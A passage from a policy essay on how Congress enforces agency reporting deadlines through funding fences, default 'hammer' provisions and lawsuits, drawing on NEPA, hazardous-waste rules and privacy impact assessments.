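The Army lost nothing by complying with the fence on its M113 upgrade, because it had to write a strategy for vehicles that it already wanted to improve. In Hegseth's case, complying would mean releasing a video that could embarrass him and support accusations that a strike was unlawful. A fence is more likely to work when officials want the money more than they want to withhold the information.

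Agencies object that penalties for lateness reward speed over content, because they get the money back when they deliver the document, however poor it is. Officials who rush a biodefense strategy, for example, can leave out the difficult decisions. GAO's audit of the 2018 biodefense strategy and the studies of drug reviews partly support this objection. It applies much less to records that already exist, such as the video Hegseth had to deliver, because taking longer to deliver them would not improve them.

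Congress can address this by making the money depend on an action that is harder to fake than a document. With the catastrophe annex, for example, it could hold back part of the department's headquarters budget until FEMA has run the exercise. A poor strategy would then at least be tested before the department got the money. Releasing the money only when a committee approves the document would be difficult, because presidents have treated such committee vetoes as unconstitutional since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one chamber overrule an executive decision.

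### Default consequences and lawsuits

Congress can also enforce a deadline by writing into the law what happens if the agency misses it. In 1984 it set a series of dates after which companies could not put untreated hazardous waste in the ground unless the EPA had issued standards for treating it. Lawyers call such a provision a hammer. It gave companies that depended on landfills a strong reason to press the EPA to finish its rules, so Congress did not have to apply all the pressure itself.

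A strategy rarely has such an obvious default, but some of the decisions inside it do. HHS and FEMA disagreed for more than a decade over who would lead in a pandemic. Congress could have made FEMA the lead unless the president named another agency by a certain date. Officials who wanted a different lead would have had to reach a decision by then, and if they failed, the states would still have known which agency was in charge. The risk is that Congress picks a bad default and nobody acts in time to change it.

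Lawsuits can give a required document force that Congress did not plan. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires agencies to write a statement on the environmental effects of major projects. It was the rough model for the privacy assessments and had the same early trouble. Its drafters assumed that agencies would comply without supervision, but many resisted. As Bamberger and Mulligan recount, a 1970 executive order then gave a White House council more power to oversee the statements, and the council issued three increasingly detailed sets of guidelines. Meanwhile, courts began halting projects whose statements fell short. Agencies adapted, and many of their employees credit the change to this outside pressure.

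Comparing the same law before and after gives stronger evidence than comparing two different laws. But the courts and the council became active in the same period, so the history can't show how much each contributed. Growing public concern about the environment might also have led some agencies to change anyway.

Privacy assessments did not get the same help. President George W. Bush's OMB left its chief privacy post empty, and by 2008 nobody had challenged an assessment in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, later filed lawsuits. Through one filed against Homeland Security in 2011, it obtained an assessment and related records, according to EPIC's *Privacy Impact Assessments*. But EPIC (2024) told OMB that over the previous decade it had found many cases in which the department, the FBI and other agencies had not completed legally required assessments.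 In an audit, GAO made 62 recommendations to agencies about gaps in their privacy programs.

The two kinds of lawsuit expose an agency to different losses. An agency that skips an environmental statement may have to stop building a dam while a court decides what it must do. EPIC's suit ended with the release of documents, a much smaller loss for a department that wants to keep its new database running.
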